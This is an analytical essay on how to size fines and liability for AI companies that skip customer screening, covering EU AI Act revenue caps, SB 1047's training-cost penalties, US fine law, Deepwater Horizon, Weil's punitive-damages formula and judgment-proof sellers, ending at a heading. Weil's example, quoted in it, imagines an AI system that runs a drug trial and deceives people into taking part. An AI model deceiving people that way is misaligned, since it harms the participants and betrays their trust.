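In the simulation, the unit cost is 30, the chance of a fine is 40% and the fine is 30% of revenue, so the cartel behaves as though the cost were about 34. It raises its price from 65 to 67 and sells 33 units instead of 35. Consumers lose about 11% of their surplus (the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay). If the authority ends the cartel after 70% of its natural life, the loss is about 8%. These results apply only to cartels that the fine fails to deter, and they assume that managers think carefully about fines when they set prices.

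This second distortion matters less for dangerous products, because selling less of them also reduces the risk that remains after screening.

The third distortion does carry over. Companies with low margins pay much more, relative to their profit, than companies with high margins. Bageri and colleagues compared revenue with profit at four companies that the Commission had punished for cartels. Revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass, 12 times at Exxon Mobil, 91.7 times at Unipetrol and 117.4 times at Panasonic. For the same illegal profit, a fine based on revenue could therefore be 20 times larger for one company than for another. The comparison covers only four companies and seems to use ordinary profits, not what each earned from the cartel, so the figure of 20 illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate the typical gap.

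A fine of 3% of revenue would take 6% of the profit of an AI company that keeps half its revenue as profit, and 60% of the profit of one that keeps 5%. The difference has little to do with how much danger either company created. A model maker that spends heavily on safety staff would have thinner margins, so the same percentage fine would take a larger share of its profit.

They recommend basing the fine on the illegal profit or the harm. In the United States the maximum fine for a cartel is the greatest of $100 million, twice the gain or twice the loss, so American courts may need to estimate the gain or loss anyway. Economists routinely estimate cartel profits for damages claims, which they can do by comparing the cartel's price with prices elsewhere. The harm from misuse of a model is harder to estimate because it depends on a few rare events. The saving from not screening is easier to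 estimate, and it would be a better base than revenue for fines for breaching the duty to screen, as long as the regulator can work out what screening costs.

### Last year's revenue

Both the 10% antitrust ceiling and the AI Act's 3% use the preceding financial year. For a company that grows by 5% a year this hardly matters, but AI companies can grow much faster. If revenue has risen *k*-fold since the base year, then

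ceiling as a share of current revenue = 3% ÷ *k*

If a fine is capped at 3% of the previous year's revenue, the cap equals 1% of current revenue for a company whose revenue has tripled in a year, 0.3% if it has grown tenfold, and 6% if it has halved.

The Act does not specify which year counts as "preceding". In antitrust cases it is the year before the Commission's decision, and the AI Act probably works the same way. Suppose a company's revenue triples each year, from €1 billion in year 1 to €27 billion in year 4. If it breaks the rules in year 2 and the Commission decides the case in year 4, the relevant revenue is €9 billion using the year before the decision, but only €1 billion using the year before the violation.

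| Base year | Revenue | 3% ceiling | Share of year 4 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, before the breach | €1 billion | €30 million | 0.1% |
| Year 3, before the decision | €9 billion | €270 million | 1% |

If the ceiling is based on revenue in the year before the decision, a slow investigation raises it for a growing company. In the table, the ceiling is 9% of the company's revenue in the year of the breach, which is closer to the 15% the company saved. The lag weakens the fine most when the breach continues up to the decision, because the company is then earning this year's revenue from the breach but paying a fine based on last year's.

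Investigations can be slow. The July regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuing. Steps such as an information request or a structured dialogue restart the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If the fine were instead based on revenue in the year before the breach, a company that kept growing could barely notice it by the time it was imposed.

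A legislature could avoid most of this by basing the fine on revenue from the preceding financial year or the latest four quarters, whichever is higher. Large companies already report quarterly results, so the extra work would be small.

### A share of the training cost: SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have based penalties on computing costs instead of sales. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a maximum penalty of 10% of those costs for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It valued that computing power at average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company could not lower the maximum penalty by using its own cheap chips.

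This penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A missing document alone would not have been enough.

The main advantage is that the base used to calculate the fine exists before the developer's first sale. The next table compares three developers that each spent €500 million on computing power to train similar models.

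| Developer | Revenue last year | AI Act ceiling | 10% of training cost | 30% of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up releasing its first product | None | €15 million | €50 million | €150 million |
| Company that sells only AI | €10 billion | €300 million | €50 million | €150 million |
| Conglomerate | €300 billion | €9 billion | €50 million | €150 million |

The revenue ceiling varies 600-fold for the same model, while the training-cost ceiling stays the same. Training cost also gives some idea of what a model can do, unlike the price of a subscription, and it cannot lag behind the company's growth as revenue does.

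A ceiling based on the cost of developing a model is fixed once the model is finished, so it is the same whether the company sells to a thousand customers or a million. If skipping screening saves $300 per sale, a $50 million penalty exceeds the savings on up to about 167,000 sales, but a company with a million unscreened sales would save $300 million. The number of violations a court counted would matter as much here as under the state laws described earlier.

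Training cost is also only loosely related to danger. As computing power gets cheaper, the same model costs less to train each year and would carry a lower penalty, though it would be just as dangerous. A small model trained on a larger one's answers might cost very little. And the definition could discourage safety work if the cost of training a model to refuse dangerous requests counted towards the total.

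Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill in September 2024 mostly concerned the same weak link between a model's cost and its danger. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not single out the penalty, but the Future of Privacy Forum lists the "steep penalties tied to compute cost" among the most controversial provisions that SB 53 left out a year later.

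New York's RAISE Act initially used a simpler form of this idea. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, exactly 10% and 30% of that threshold. A fixed sum is easier to apply, but the maximum is the same for a company that spent $100 million and one that spent $5 billion. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $500 million for the second company's first violation.

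## Setting the fine by the harm or the risk

A fine based on revenue or training cost can be very large and still be unrelated to the damage. Some American penalties are based on the damage instead. They can reach billions of dollars even when the company earned very little from the act, but officials must first prove the loss or at least measure a proxy for it.

### Twice the gain or twice the loss

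The Alternative Fines Act applies to almost every kind of federal crime. An organisation convicted of a felony ordinarily faces a fine of up to $500,000, unless the law it broke sets a higher maximum. Under the Act (U.S. Code, 2011), a court can instead fine it up to twice the gross gain from the offence or twice the gross loss to other people, whichever is greater.

Suppose a jury convicts the company in the $2,000 example over one attack that cost its victims $10 million. The maximum fine rises from $500,000 to twice the loss, or $20 million. If half of all harmful cases ended in a fine of twice the loss, the average fine per harmful case would equal the harm. In the example only one in five does, so the fine would have to be $50 million. But $20 million is still about 133 times the $150,000 at which screening becomes worthwhile.

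Prosecutors may struggle to get that far. Selling model access to an unscreened customer is not in itself a federal crime, so they would need a charge such as fraud or a wilful sanctions violation. They would also have to prove the loss to a jury. A federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw quotes the Act alongside *Apprendi v. New Jersey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact, other than a past conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. In 2012 the Court applied this rule to criminal fines in a case about Southern Union, a gas company that had stored mercury without a permit. The law allowed a fine of $50,000 a day, and the trial judge counted 762 days, for a maximum of $38.1 million. The Court held that the jury should have decided the number of days.

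A judge can also disregard gain and loss if calculating them would "unduly complicate or prolong" the sentencing, an exception that the Justice Department (2024) repeats in its manual for tax prosecutors. A dispute over how much a model contributed to an attack seems to fit this exception. If the judge refused to hear it, the maximum would fall back to $500,000, which is 5% of the loss.

### How judges choose a figure below the maximum

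Federal judges consult sentencing guidelines but do not have to follow them. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the judge first sets a base fine, which is the greatest of three amounts: a sum from a table of offence levels, the organisation's gain, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Under the guidelines, gain includes money saved, such as the cost of required tests that a defence contractor skips. By that definition, the company that skipped screening on 500 sales gained $150,000.

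The judge then works out a culpability score, which sets a range of multipliers. Every organisation starts with five points. It gains points if managers took part in the offence or ignored it, and loses points for an effective compliance programme, for reporting itself or for cooperating. The next table applies this to a company of 600 employees that recklessly caused a $10 million loss.

| Facts | Score | Multipliers | Guideline range |
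|---|---|---|---|
| A senior manager looked away, and the company did not cooperate | 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $16 million to $32 million |
| A senior manager looked away, but the company cooperated and accepted responsibility | 6 | 1.2 to 2.4 | $12 million to $24 million |
| A junior salesman evaded a working compliance programme, and the company promptly reported it | Below 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $500,000 to $2 million |

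The Alternative Fines Act would cap the fine at $20 million in each case if prosecutors brought a single charge. The gap between the top and bottom rows is the kind of leniency that Craswell argues can replace part of a fine. Even the lowest figure is more than the company saved by not screening.

If the company was careless but not reckless, the $10 million is not counted in the comparison, although the table of offence levels may reflect some of it. The judge may also divide the loss among several wrongdoers according to their culpability, so a seller could argue that most of it should be assigned to the attacker.

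Judges do not often use these fine rules, which cover only certain kinds of offence and exclude environmental crimes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission recorded 110 cases against organisations in fiscal 2025 and could confirm that judges applied the fine rules in 36 of them. In 35 of those 36, the organisation had no compliance programme. This may be because companies with good programmes avoid prosecution, or because the discount for having a programme persuades few companies to build one. The largest sum in the table of offence levels was $150 million until 1 November 2026, when the Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revised the amounts.

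### Deepwater Horizon

The Clean Water Act sets a maximum fine per barrel of oil spilled, so officials can fine a company without putting a value on the damage. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, oil poured from BP's well for 87 days. At the time, the government could seek up to $1,100 a barrel without proving fault, and up to $4,300 a barrel if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Oil sold for about $80 a barrel that spring, so the two caps were roughly 14 and 54 times the price.

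The government had to prove that BP was responsible for the well, how much oil reached the water and how badly the company had behaved, but not what the oil did to any beach, fishery or hotel. In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier found gross negligence and wilful misconduct, partly because staff had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. A separate phase of the trial dealt with the amount of oil. The government argued for about 4.2 million barrels and BP for about 2.45 million. In January 2015 the judge put the figure at 3.19 million, after subtracting the oil that BP had captured before it reached the sea.

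| | Per barrel | For 3.19 million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum without fault | $1,100 | $3.5 billion |
| Maximum for gross negligence | $4,300 | $13.7 billion |
| BP's settlement | About $1,724 | $5.5 billion |
| Penalty for Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well | $50 | $159.5 million |

The finding of gross negligence nearly quadrupled the cap, while the dispute over the number of barrels could have changed it by a factor of 1.7 at most. Anadarko owed a penalty as a part-owner, although it had not run the drilling and the judge did not find it at fault. The actual penalties were well below the caps because the Act requires the judge to weigh factors such as culpability, other penalties for the same incident and efforts to limit the damage.

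BP also pleaded guilty to crimes and paid a criminal fine of $1.256 billion. The 11 manslaughter counts and one count of obstructing Congress carried the ordinary $500,000 each, $6 million in total. The other $1.25 billion was for two environmental misdemeanours, and fines that large must have relied on the rule allowing up to twice the gain or loss. The deaths added little to the total because a death is not a pecuniary loss in the way a ruined fishing season is.

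A per-barrel penalty works for oil spills because oil is measured in barrels and each one does broadly similar damage. A legislature could set a similar penalty for each stolen data record. At $100 a record, the seller whose model helped steal 600,000 card numbers would face up to $60 million, and nobody would need to trace each fraudulent purchase. It is much harder to find a unit for an attack on a power grid or for a pathogen.

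### Near misses and catastrophes

If BP's crew had misread the same test and the well had held by luck, the per-barrel penalty would have been zero. A company that skips screening and happens to cause no harm is in a similar position, because the Alternative Fines Act then caps its fine at $500,000 or twice its gain. The sentencing guidelines allow a judge to consider a threatened loss of life, but mainly when choosing a fine within the guideline range. With a base fine of $150,000 and a score of 6, that range is $180,000 to $360,000, regardless of how many people the company endangered.

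Under the guidelines' one rule on future harm, a court that can reasonably estimate the harm an offence will cause may order the organisation to set up a trust fund large enough to deal with it. The rule suits cases such as buried chemical waste, which will keep leaking. It does not cover a danger that has already passed, and a company selling access to an AI model can usually end any continuing danger by closing the customer's account.

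Very large harms cause the opposite difficulty. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. At $14.2 million a life, that would cover about 700 deaths. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the amount that insurers could feasibly cover at about $20 billion. The company pays nothing for harm beyond what it and its insurers can cover. If there is a one-in-500 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and only $20 billion could be collected, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the company expects to pay only $40 million, or 2% of it. It might pay nothing in the worst cases, because there may be no functioning court or nobody left to sue.

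In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, Anthropic favoured holding companies responsible for catastrophes that had occurred over enforcing rules beforehand. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that such a law could do nothing about the risks that worried Anthropic most, because payment would be due only when nobody could collect it.

### Weil's proposal

Weil wants courts to charge for the uninsurable risk earlier, when a smaller, related harm occurs. The procedure has four steps.

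1. An AI system causes a harm small enough for the company to pay for, and the victims sue.
2. The court asks whether the same failure could easily have led to a catastrophe too large for anybody to insure.
3. It estimates the expected harm from that risk, judged by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
4. It adds that sum to the victims' compensation as punitive damages.

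Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. This is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

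The division among victims is more complicated when their injuries differ. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil sets out the calculation for researchers, gives a formula that amounts to

award = *N* × (*v* ÷ *V*) × (*e* ÷ *E*)

Here *N* is the expected uninsurable harm, *v* is this victim's loss and *V* is the total compensable loss that the company should have expected. The term *e* measures how much precautions against this injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of this injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average of *e* over all compensable harm.

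In the $2,000 example, suppose each unscreened sale also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is $1 million of expected harm per sale, and $500 million over 500 sales. The five customers who misuse the model still cause $10 million of harm each. Four of them break into computer systems, and the fifth sends fake invoices. Safeguards against break-ins would reduce the catastrophic risk by the same proportion as the break-ins, so *e* is 1 for those victims. Safeguards against fake invoices would barely reduce that risk, so *e* is 0.1. The average, *E*, is 0.82.

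| Victim | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four break-in victims | $10 million | 500 × (10 ÷ 50) × (1 ÷ 0.82) = $122 million |
| The invoice fraud victim | $10 million | 500 × (10 ÷ 50) × (0.1 ÷ 0.82) = $12 million |

The punitive damages total $500 million. If the company blocked only the invoice fraud, it would save $10 million in compensation but still owe the $500 million in punitive damages, divided among the four remaining victims at $125 million each. The company can lower the punitive damages only by lowering the catastrophic risk.

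The awards match the risk only if every victim sues and wins. In the example, one harmful case in five ends in a penalty, so the company would pay about $100 million on average for a $500 million risk. A court would also have to multiply the awards by five. This is the usual correction for the chance of escaping a penalty, but Weil's formula does not include it.

Weil's drug trial example has a related problem. An award of $2 billion is right if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, the company would pay $2 billion one time in ten, or $200 million on average, for a risk worth $2 billion. The formula corrects for this as long as *V* is the loss expected in advance, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. Each victim's punitive damages would then be $200 million, for a total of $20 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating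 *V* from the harm the system has actually done, which would remove the correction.

The scheme therefore depends on how often smaller harms occur, which Weil calls warning shots. If there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, he says, punitive damages can deal with catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that loss. With $10 billion of insurance, the limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost about $14 trillion at the government's figure, more than either limit.

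A near miss that injures nobody still carries no penalty under this scheme, because there is no plaintiff. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to what Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage and revealed a larger danger, but Hugging Face would have to sue.

### The objections

American courts award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and most AI accidents will involve neither. Weil accepts this, but argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the requirement fits badly with deterrence, since a careful company can still create a large risk that it does not pay for. State courts can drop the requirement, but not for AI alone, and he thinks legislation is the more likely route. Companies would also know the rule in advance under a statute, while a court can announce it only when ruling on harm that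 has already happened.

Courts have no precedent for punitive damages based on harm that never happened. They sometimes raise an award because a defendant has injured many people who will never sue, but those people were hurt. Weil replies that both kinds of award are meant to make the defendant bear the full cost of its conduct. That is a good argument to make to a legislature but a weak one to make to a trial judge. Constitutional limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages are another obstacle, since the punitive award in Weil's own example is 200 times the compensation.

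The most practical objection is that juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities. In the drug trial, changing the chance of catastrophe from one in 500 to one in 5,000 cuts the total from $2 billion to $200 million, and each side could find an expert to defend its figure. Weil told AXRP that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as they are not biased, because companies respond to the average award they expect. But that average falls if a company can't pay the largest awards in full. If half of all juries awarded $4 billion and half awarded nothing, the average would be the correct $2 billion, but a company that could pay at most $3 billion would expect to pay only $1.5 billion on average.

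Weil also points out that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. He says a jury is at least better placed than a regulator to make one, since it has seen how the system failed. This advantage is limited mainly to knowing which questions to ask. By his own account, experts may use the failure to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but they should not raise their probabilities because of it, since the company did not know about the failure when it released the system.

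Model evaluations could help estimate the risk. Weil suggests testing whether a system could follow each route to catastrophe and, if so, how likely it is to do so. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a lower bound, since nobody will think of every route. A fixed formula would leave juries less discretion. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that multiplies damages by a fixed factor for each danger sign on a checklist, so three signs mean multiplying by that factor three times. Weil considers this arbitrary because many of the signs are matters of degree and the formula weights them all equally, though he would welcome a simple formula that tracked the risk well enough.

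Companies might also learn to prevent warning shots without making their systems safer. The terms *e* and *E* are meant to stop this, but they are probably the hardest numbers in the formula to estimate, and an error in them would reward companies for fixing the wrong things.

### Tort law or regulation first

Weil wants AI policy to centre on tort law, the part of civil law under which victims sue for injuries, and to use subsidies, direct regulation and treaties to fill the gaps. He was still presenting the framework at Harvard in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026), and no American legislature seems to have enacted the punitive damages part.

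van der Merwe and colleagues put regulation first and give lawsuits a supporting role. Damages cannot deter harm that would cost more than the company is worth, and lawsuits are slow. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most cases settle without producing any new law. Harms such as election interference rarely give an individual a claim at all. They also worry that the companies that deploy most eagerly will be the ones that most underestimate the danger, since a company fears liability only for risks it believes in.

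They still want lawsuits alongside the rules, because an industry can influence one regulator more easily than many courts, and a court can judge a new practice that no rule mentions. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, so the threat of damages adds to the regulator's fine. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds tort law reasonably well suited to ordinary accidents, but argues that tort law's weaknesses are greatest in governing the development of frontier models.

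Weil's main reply is that neither regulators nor companies know which rules would make these systems safe. A rule can require a known precaution but cannot make a company look for a better one. Strict liability can, because the company pays for whatever risk remains. He concedes that lawsuits work badly if warning shots are rare, if companies move abroad or if governments take over AI development. He also concedes that liability cannot reach very indirect effects, such as when one company's release pushes its rivals to hurry. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a problem that Weil's argument leaves out. He argues that strict liability could make insurance so expensive that the liability hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

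The two sides disagree less about individual cases than their labels suggest. Regulation has the stronger case for customer screening, because officials can describe the precaution in a sentence and nobody has to estimate the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil's approach is more useful for the danger that remains after screening, because no regulator can yet write a rule for it and a company that has met every requirement would otherwise pay nothing.

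A legislature could also let a regulator use Weil's calculation to set civil penalties outside tort law. The regulator would not need a victim, so it could fine a company for a near miss, and the malice requirement would not apply. An official with a technical staff, instead of a jury, would estimate the one-in-a-million chance. The official would still have to defend the estimate in court, and the company would still have to be able to pay.

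## Checking whether the company can pay

A fine can take only what a company has. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes, even if it can pay a large part. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard economic account of the consequences. In one of its examples, someone who owns $30,000 loses $30,000 whether they cause $100,000 of harm or $1 million, so the loss above $30,000 has no effect on their decisions. In a larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage because it can lose no more than the $100 million.

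### Where a larger fine stops working

Let *A* be the most a company could pay. Then

payment = the smaller of the fine and *A*

Suppose the company in the $2,000 example is a start-up that could raise at most $20 million. One harmful case in five ends in a penalty, so the fine must be five times the harm for the average penalty per harmful case to equal the harm.

| Harm | Fine that matches it | What the company pays | Average payment per harmful case | Share of the harm it bears |
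|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million | 100% |
| $10 million | $50 million | $20 million | $4 million | 40% |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | $20 million | $4 million | 0.04% |

Doubling the fine in the second row to $100 million would change nothing, because the company would still pay $20 million, which is all it owns. Officials penalise one harmful case in five, so each fine must be five times the harm, and the company can pay that in full only if the harm is $4 million or less. For larger harms, officials can raise the average payment only by penalising cases more often. If they penalised two in five, the company would pay an average of $8 million for each $10 million harm, instead of $4 million.

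The same company can still afford a fine large enough to make it screen its customers, which is only $150,000 per penalised case, whatever the harm. Shavell points out that a company gains more from care under a fault rule, where a careful company escapes liability altogether, than under strict liability, where care only makes a payment less likely. With the half-effective screening described earlier, the fine had to exceed $300,000 under strict liability, but $150,000 is enough under a fault rule. A company with $200,000 would therefore screen only under the fault rule. Under either rule, a company with so few assets could not pay for the harm that screening fails to stop.

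Officials should also compare *A* with the total fines the company is likely to owe, and check whether money has been leaving it. If the company makes 50,000 unscreened sales, it saves $15 million and can expect about 100 fines of $150,000, which also total $15 million. But if the owners pay themselves most of the savings and leave $5 million in the company, it can pay only 33 of those fines in full, and the owners keep the rest of the savings.

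To estimate *A*, officials can add up the company's cash, its unused credit and whatever it could sell, then subtract the debts that rank ahead of the fine. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with collateral come first. If the company is liquidated, fines and punitive damages are paid after the claims of ordinary creditors, including victims seeking compensation. The federal sentencing guidelines also require judges to reduce a criminal fine that would prevent an organisation from compensating its victims. A company with $20 million in assets and $15 million in secured loans has at most $5 million for everyone else.

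### Evidence from oil wells and toxic waste

Whether companies really behave this way is an empirical question, and two good studies of pollution suggest that some do.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas operators to put up financial security against the cost of cleaning up their wells. This was usually a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a set sum if the operator does not. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to test the effect of making companies bear costs they could otherwise have escaped through bankruptcy. The state phased the rule in between March 2002 and February 2003, as each operator's annual licence came up for renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when the rule would apply to them.

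The industry included thousands of tiny firms. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, the smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year. About 16% of operators left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with roughly 10% without it. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5%.

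The environmental changes were larger. Departing firms went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month to about three. Relative to the number of sites they operated, the decline was 65% overall and 76% among smaller firms. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, and well blowouts fell by 69%.

Some of this improvement came from better practices and some from bad operators leaving. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their prices partly on each driller's safety record, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production.

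The weakest part of the study is the blowout figure, because Boomhower could count blowouts only for the whole state. With neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the decline was 51% instead of 69%. The other results mostly compare Texas before and after one date, although the state's other new rules in those years were largely procedural. An oil operator's clean-up bill is also fairly predictable, which made the risk much easier to insure than a rare attack using an AI model.

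The law did not end the problem, partly because the bonds were small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that an operator with 100 or more wells had to post $250,000, which is at most $2,500 a well, while plugging a typical abandoned well cost $20,000 to $40,000. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported nearly 8,900 wells without an owner. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the state's bill for plugging and cleaning them up has reached a record $202 million.

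The other study is about parent companies. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the US government can charge the owners and operators of toxic sites for cleanup. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent company liable if it controlled, or could have controlled, the subsidiary that polluted the site. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*. After that, a parent that had not run the site itself could generally lose no more than it had invested in the subsidiary.

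Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling newly protected parent companies with plants in regions where parents were already protected. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, which rules out many other explanations. In the newly protected regions, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% over the next five years.

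Output and employment at the plants hardly changed, but the plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as Shavell's theory predicts. Share prices of the most exposed parent companies rose by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing, so investors seem to have thought the protection was valuable.

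An increase of 5% to 9% is modest. Plants still faced other waste laws, and most could probably pay for their own clean-ups. The companies reported their own emissions. Nearly 85% of the observations showed no release into the ground, so the estimate depends on a minority of plants. Even so, the study is good evidence that a parent takes less care when it can leave a subsidiary to pay for the clean-up. The sums can be large. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco, but both companies went bankrupt and it recovered only a fraction.

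### Which AI sellers could pay

Companies that sell model access range from some of the most valuable in the world to one person with a website. The next table shows three invented but plausible sellers. As in the $2,000 example, it assumes that one in 500 unscreened sales and one in five harmful cases end in a fine.

| Seller | Most it can pay | Average cost per unscreened sale at that fine | Does it screen for $300? | Largest harm a fine can match |
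|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | $40 million | Yes | $4 billion |
| Start-up | $20 million | $40,000 | Yes | $4 million |
| Reseller | $50,000 | $100 | No | $10,000 |

The large developer's $20 billion is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because a large AI developer can have very high revenue and still lose money every year. Suppose it takes in $40 billion and spends $60 billion, with investors supplying the difference. It could pay a $50 million fine with what it spends in about seven hours, and a fine of 3% of revenue, or $1.2 billion, with what it spends in about a week. Whether it would rather pay such fines than comply is a separate question. A $20 billion bill would double the amount it had to raise that year, and it would have to ask investors for the money just after its model had helped cause a disaster.

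BP was in a better position after Deepwater Horizon. It put the total cost at about $65 billion and met part of it by selling oil fields and other assets that the spill had not damaged. Most of an AI developer's value lies in the future sales that investors expect. A recall order or the loss of its main customers could destroy much of that value just when the company had to pay. Its stock market value or latest fundraising price is therefore a poor guide to *A*.

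Insurance does not seem to add much to a company's ability to pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was wrong but agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need. At $14.2 million a life, $300 million would compensate for about 21 deaths. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are private, so a regulator would probably have to ask for current figures. Ordinary business insurance may also exclude the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published optional wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026.

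A start-up's ability to pay depends heavily on timing. If it raises $30 million and spends $2 million a month, it could pay $20 million after five months and nothing after 15. An investigation that takes two years will probably end after the money is gone. A regulator that suspects a serious violation may need to ask a court to freeze part of the company's funds early, but the freeze could ruin the business before anyone has proved a case.

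The reseller buys access to other companies' models and sells it under its own name. It has almost nothing to lose, so a $50 million fine would have the same effect on it as a $50,000 one. It is the only seller in the table that no fine could persuade to screen. A rule that puts the duty to screen on whoever deals with the customer would not work on sellers of this kind, and dangerous customers would have a reason to look for them.

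### Insurance and bonds

The obvious remedy is to require sellers to buy liability insurance. Shavell explains why many will not buy it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victim would otherwise bear.

Compulsory insurance makes the seller pay for those losses in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, imagines somebody with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. If they must buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save them $100 in expected payments without insurance, but $500 in premiums with it.

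But the extra $400 appears only if the insurer can see whether the customer took the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and full cover removes most of the customer's reason to be careful. In Shavell's 1986 paper, a utility with $200 million of its own and $1 billion of compulsory insurance might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at stake.

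With compulsory insurance, the insurer would monitor the company. It could easily check a sample of sales records to see whether the company screens its customers, but would find it harder to judge whether staff follow up suspicious activity properly or how well researchers tested a model before release. So compulsory insurance probably suits the duty to screen better than the risk that remains after screening, although outside money is most needed to cover that remaining risk.

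Insurance premiums would be high because insurers have little experience of AI losses, and sellers who cannot afford them would leave the market. Some of those sellers ought to leave, as in Texas, but others might be worth keeping. A company whose product is useful enough to justify a $10,000 expected loss may not have $10,000 before it starts trading.

A legislature should also require companies to carry insurance for compensation but not let insurance cover the fine. If an insurer pays the fine, it affects the company only through its next premium. California and New York already bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, which limits how much insurance could help pay the awards that Weil proposes.

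A simpler rule would require every seller to have a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) finds that the best minimum is always below the full harm, because a higher one excludes companies that could easily pay for the harm they should expect to cause. In the earlier paper's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars in losses, but its expected harm is only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. The rule would also require officials to check each company's accounts without giving anyone a new reason to check its conduct.

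Bonds work better for small sellers. Suppose the law requires the reseller to deposit $200,000 in cash before it can sell model access, and to forfeit it if officials prove that it sold without screening. An unscreened sale would then cost the reseller $400 on average instead of $100, so screening would be cheaper. If the reseller borrows the deposit at 8%, it pays $16,000 a year in interest, or $32 a sale on 500 sales. A reseller that has forfeited its deposit may have nothing more to lose, so officials would have to stop it from trading until it replaced the money.

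A bond from an insurer costs the reseller less but deters it less directly, because the insurer's money is at stake. The insurer therefore has to monitor the reseller. It can demand collateral, charge more to sellers with bad records or refuse to cover them, and in Texas these measures pushed many bad operators out. The Texas experience also suggests that the state should review the size of the bond regularly, because clean-up costs there rose and the bonds covered only a small part of them.

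### Reaching the parent company

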